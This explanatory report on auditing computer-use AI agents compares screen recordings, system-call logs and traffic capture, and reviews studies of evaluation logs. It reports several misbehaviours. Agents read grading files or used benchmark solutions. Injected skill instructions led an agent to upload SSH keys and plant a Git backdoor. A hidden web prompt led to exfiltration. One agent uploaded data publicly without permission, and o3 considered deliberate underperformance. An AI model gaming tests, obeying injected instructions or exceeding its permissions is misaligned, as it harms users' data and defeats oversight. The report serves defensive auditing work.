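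None of these studies measures how often an auditor can find the root cause from a recording alone, but their examples indicate which causes one can find that way.

An auditor can identify the cause of a failure from a recording when the fault is visible and the rival explanations would look different on screen. Examples include a human-verification test that blocks the agent, a wrong item chosen from a menu, a required step left out, a warning that the agent dismissed, and a loop in which it repeats an action that has no effect. In each case, the auditor can name the step and say what the agent should have done. That may be all a client needs to write a better instruction or restrict what the agent may do.

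More often, a recording narrows down the possible causes. If the pointer lands beside the Send button, the model may have chosen the wrong coordinates, or the harness may have converted them wrongly. If every click misses by the same proportion, a scaling fault is much more likely. The agent Clevrr-Computer had a fault that could produce this pattern, because it gave its model a screen size of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels for every display. An input log, or a re-run at a different resolution, could then help identify the cause. Recordings also narrow down the causes of late updates and double clicks. The frames are good evidence of what appeared on screen, if the recorder captured it, but the inputs can only be inferred.

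A screen recording doesn't show the model's reasons for an action, which matters because errors in reasoning and control are the largest category in *CUADebug*. The auditor can often find the step at which such an error took effect, but can't assign two of the subtypes without the agent's own text: actions that contradict its stated plan (9 runs) and false memories that it asserts (2 runs). The recording also doesn't show prompts that exceed a limit, altered tool requests, or any activity that never reaches the display.

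When the evidence doesn't identify a single cause, the auditor should report the step where the error occurred and the causes that remain possible. For the lamps, the finding might read: "The agent set the quantity to 2 before adding the lamp. The recording rules out a double click and a late page update. It does not show whether the agent misread the instruction or had another reason for choosing 2."

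## System-level records and what the screen does not show

An agent can read files, start programs and exchange data with servers while the display stays the same. To find such activity, an auditor needs a record from below the graphical interface. The operating system can provide one by logging system calls, which are the requests a program makes whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a server.

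### AgentSpy

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. The researchers tested it on command-line agents and did not record a screen, so any lesson for GUI agents is an inference.

AgentSpy prepares the virtual machine, starts recording, runs the agent and stops recording before it copies out the results, so software installed during setup doesn't show up as something the agent did. Linux's audit system logs the system calls, and a network monitor supplies the names of the hosts the agent contacted. To keep the log manageable, AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls that don't name a file, program or host, such as memory management calls.

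It then turns the log into a graph. The run is in the centre, surrounded by one node for each command, file and host, and each connecting line gives the type of action and how often it occurred. The graph doesn't link the outer nodes to each other, so it can show that a run read a private file and contacted an unknown host, but not that the file went to that host. To check that, an auditor has to return to the log, which records the time and process of each call.

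The graphs make it possible to compare repeated runs of a task. For one type of resource, such as hosts, the similarity of runs a and b is

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r))

where pₐ(r) is the share of run a's contacts that went to host r. If run a divides its contacts equally between two hosts and run b uses only one of them, the similarity is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. AgentSpy averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

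Bühler and colleagues used 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark whose tasks come with "skills" (folders of instructions and helper scripts). OpenAI's Codex attempted each task three times with each of three models: GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task were more similar to each other than the runs in a set that included another task. The test was fairly easy, because the other task was always the one with the most different skills.

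The more useful result for an auditor comes from runs that looked successful. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on them and flagged 16 combinations (18%) for activity unrelated to the task. In 6 of the 88, all with DeepSeek's model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. The researchers also flagged 15 of the 88 (17%), including some of the 16, because at least one run reached the result without the guidance in the skills. In 2 of those 15, the agent used the benchmark's own solution.

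The 18% probably overstates the problem. One task was to find invented entries in a bibliography, and the researchers flagged a run in which the agent searched the web for suspicious titles. Many clients would consider that reasonable. The study also compares AgentSpy with tests of the finished result, so it doesn't show how much of this activity an auditor could have found in the agent's internal trace.

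### One command in the trace, several actions in the log

The bibliography task also shows that a trace can leave out network connections. In one run, the agent wrote a short script to look up titles in Crossref, a registry of publications. The trace records the script as a single action, while the system log records 35 connections to Crossref for seven titles. These connections were harmless, but a trace can hide an attack in the same way.

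To illustrate this, Bühler and colleagues added an instruction to the task's skill that tells the agent to refresh a cache by running `sync_cache.sh` before it reports its results. The script first uploads the user's private SSH keys, which can give access to other computers, and then runs the validation the task requires.

| Internal trace | System log |
|---|---|
| The agent ran `sync_cache.sh`, which finished without an error | A shell started `sync_cache.sh` |
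| | The program curl opened the private key `id_rsa` |
| | curl connected to `drop.example.net` |

A recording of the terminal might be no better than the trace, because it would show the command and the script's output, and the attacker controls that output.

The researchers also measured how well fixed rules detect such attacks. They took five attacks from the Skill-Inject benchmark, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. Codex, now running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. It carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs and in none of the other 32.

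All four misses were backdoors. The script added an outside address to the settings of Git, a program that stores versions of code, so that the agent might later send code there. This broke none of the rules, because the script changed a folder where the agent was allowed to write and made no outside connection. An auditor with system-level records can still miss harmful activity that nobody thought to look for.

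### From command lines to graphical interfaces

If a GUI agent on the auditor's machine also runs commands, a system log should reveal the same kinds of activity. The log is less informative about clicks. Suppose the agent accepts Maria's meeting in a webmail page. The browser probably already has a connection to the mail server, and AgentSpy leaves out most calls that use an already open connection or file. Even a log of every call would show only encrypted data going to the server, while the recording would show whether the agent accepted or declined.

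A GUI agent's activity is also harder to identify. AgentSpy logs activity under the agent's user account and follows the programs the agent starts. But a GUI agent often clicks in a program that was already running, so if it saves an email attachment, the new file appears in the log under the mail program. An auditor would have to log the whole machine, keep other activity off it and match the log to the recording by time.

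*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds another record, the agent's exchange with its model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, but the tool reads it inside the agent's process, before encryption or after decryption. It then links the model's answers to system calls by checking whether the agent or one of its child processes made the call, whether the call came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the answer, and whether the two share text such as a file name.

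In one test, the instructions for building a program sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a list of the computer's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and an AI model that read them recognised the attack. Zheng and colleagues report only three such case studies, so they give no rate of missed attacks or false alarms.

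The method is useful for closed products because it doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. When used on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it required no changes to the agent and slowed three tasks by an average of 2.9%. An auditor could try it on a closed GUI agent if the software that calls the model runs on a machine the auditor controls and uses an encryption library the tool supports.

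### Products that mix the screen with other channels

Several current products use the screen for only part of their work. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Cowork first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there isn't one, it may use a browser, and it operates desktop programs through the screen only after that. Asked to reply to Maria, Cowork could send the message through its Gmail connector without opening an inbox. A screen recording would show Cowork's own account of what it did, but no reply box and no click on Send.

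Even when Cowork operates a desktop program, a screen recording may not show the work. On macOS 15 or later, Cowork uses background windows by default so that the user can keep working. An auditor can make it take over the screen by switching it to "Full control", but the test then no longer reflects the product's normal behaviour. Anthropic offers this kind of computer use only on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans, while the compliance transcripts that could show what the recording misses come only with Enterprise.

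An auditor who lacks a screen recording may find other records on the disk. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* reports that after a session was deleted, Cowork had removed the screenshots but left files with the complete tool-call histories of its child agents (helpers that the main agent starts). The firm observed this in one version, and Anthropic may have changed it since. According to Pluto Security, Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The computer's system log might therefore show only the virtual machine's activity as a whole, without the programs inside it.

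OpenAI says that ChatGPT Work may also choose to use a connected app, its cloud browser or both, and that it can continue after the user closes the computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* adds that an event such as a new Gmail message can start a task, and that the desktop version can use local files and programs. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* reports that, in the cloud, the agent has a virtual machine and a separate Chrome browser that it operates through tool calls. A recording of the browser would not show the work done in the virtual machine.

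Bühler and colleagues cite a case where such a gap could mislead an auditor, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but its browser tool could cite only web addresses. To get an address it could cite, the agent uploaded the data to a public website without permission. If the upload didn't go through the browser, a browser recording would show the agent citing a page with correct data, but not that the agent had put the data there.

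### Substitutes for the missing records

The table lists what a screen recording may leave out and what an auditor can collect instead.

| Missing record | Substitute on the auditor's machine | What the substitute leaves out | When the agent runs in the vendor's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and programs used | System-call log | The meaning of a change | Fails |
| Network activity | Network log | The contents of encrypted traffic | Fails: it shows only the connection to the vendor |
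| Background tabs and windows | DOM or accessibility snapshots | Changes between snapshots | Fails unless the vendor supplies snapshots |
| Server-side effects | Environment probe; account history | Effects the service doesn't show its user | Still works |
| Memory | Copies of the product's memory page before and after the run | Which memories affected the run | Still works if the vendor displays them |
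| Prompts | The user's instruction; captured model traffic | Text added on the vendor's servers | Only the user's instruction |
| Tool results | Captured model traffic; log files left by the product | Results that never reach the machine | Fails unless the product displays them |
| Reasoning | None; displayed text may not reflect what drove the action | | None |
| Model version | None; the selected setting and date narrow it down | Changes the vendor doesn't announce | None; the setting and date are still available |

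An auditor of a hosted agent therefore cannot use any substitute that requires access to the agent's machine. The auditor can still check the accounts the agent used, whether it acted through a connector, a browser or the screen.

Account history can also help distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. OpenAI's cloud browser keeps its own signed-in sessions, so a service that lists sessions may show the agent's separately. An agent working in the user's own Chrome shares the user's session, so the account history may not show which of them acted.

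The auditor should save some of these records before the run. Users can edit or delete what Claude remembers at any time, so the memory page after an incident may differ from what the agent had available during it. The auditor should also note the model setting. ChatGPT Work has a "Default" option that combines models and reasoning levels on one slider, so the word "Default" in a screenshot doesn't identify the model that did the work.

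### The argument for log analysis

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that an agent's benchmark score isn't credible unless someone has examined the logs. These logs cover the agent's inputs, each step of its execution, and its output with the grading. The paper identifies three problems with relying on scores alone.

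A score may misrepresent what the agent can do. Web agents have found a benchmark's answers in public repositories and copied them. Errors in the test can instead lower a score. Researchers at Transluce raised one agent's result on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software.

An agent that does well on a benchmark may also do worse in real use, for example because human-verification tests and pop-ups keep stopping it. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which about half of the code changes that passed a benchmark's tests would not have satisfied the projects' maintainers. That study is weaker support for logging the agent's steps, since maintainers can judge code quality from the finished code.

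A good score can also hide harmful behaviour. In a study of web agents that had to follow a policy document, the agents violated the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

These examples come from published reports and from the researchers' reading of hundreds of logs. They show that each problem occurs, but not how often. Kirgis and colleagues analysed 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent answers a simulated customer, looks up bookings and must follow the airline's rules. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the expected answer broke the airline's rules, and in others the database was wrong or the simulated customer's instructions were unclear.

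When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent would pass five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. From these averages, the share on the removed tasks alone must have been

(50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) / 25 = 1.6%

The score doubled because half the tasks were almost impossible to pass reliably. The original score therefore understated the agents' reliability on sound tasks, but the result doesn't show that they would have passed corrected versions of the flawed ones.

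The case study also shows that people can disagree about a complete log. A team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark by hand, and Kirgis and colleagues agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5, given the full logs, flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and Kirgis and colleagues considered only 66% of those flags correct. They claim that evaluators need logs, but not that logs are sufficient.

System-level records can matter even when the outcome is known. A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that succeeded through a shortcut may fail when the setting changes slightly. This is a good argument when a buyer is deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it is weaker when a client only wants to know whether Maria received a reply, because the client can ask her.

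### How far recordings can replace logs for closed products

Recordings help most in judging whether an agent's ability carries over to real use. An auditor can test the finished product on the websites where the client will use it and see from the recording how often a pop-up blocks the agent or a person has to step in. The recording may not show whether the agent stopped because it reached a limit on steps or tokens.

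On 13 of the sound tasks in the airline benchmark, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for instance by granting a refund the rules prohibited. To repeat this test on a closed customer-service product, an auditor would need the rules, a recording of the chat and a check of the booking afterwards, but no internal trace.

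Recordings are less useful for deciding whether a score reflects ability. An auditor who designs the test already has the part of the log that covers the instruction, the starting conditions and the grading rules, and can check these for errors. A recording can also show visible shortcuts, such as a browser page that contains the answers. But if the agent reads a grading file with a background command, as some agents did in the AgentSpy study, the recording may show nothing unusual.

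Kirgis and colleagues point out that a safety analysis may need only a few confirmed incidents. If a recording shows an agent making a prohibited payment, the auditor can report the violation without knowing why it happened. A recording with no visible violation is much weaker evidence that the agent behaved safely, because an upload like the one in the altered skill might never appear on the screen.

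Some safety problems leave no evidence outside the model's reasoning. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test, then answered honestly. A recording, a system log and a check of the result could all be the same as if the model had never considered it. Kirgis and colleagues propose redacting logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access, because they expect vendors to object that releasing the logs would expose trade secrets and private data.
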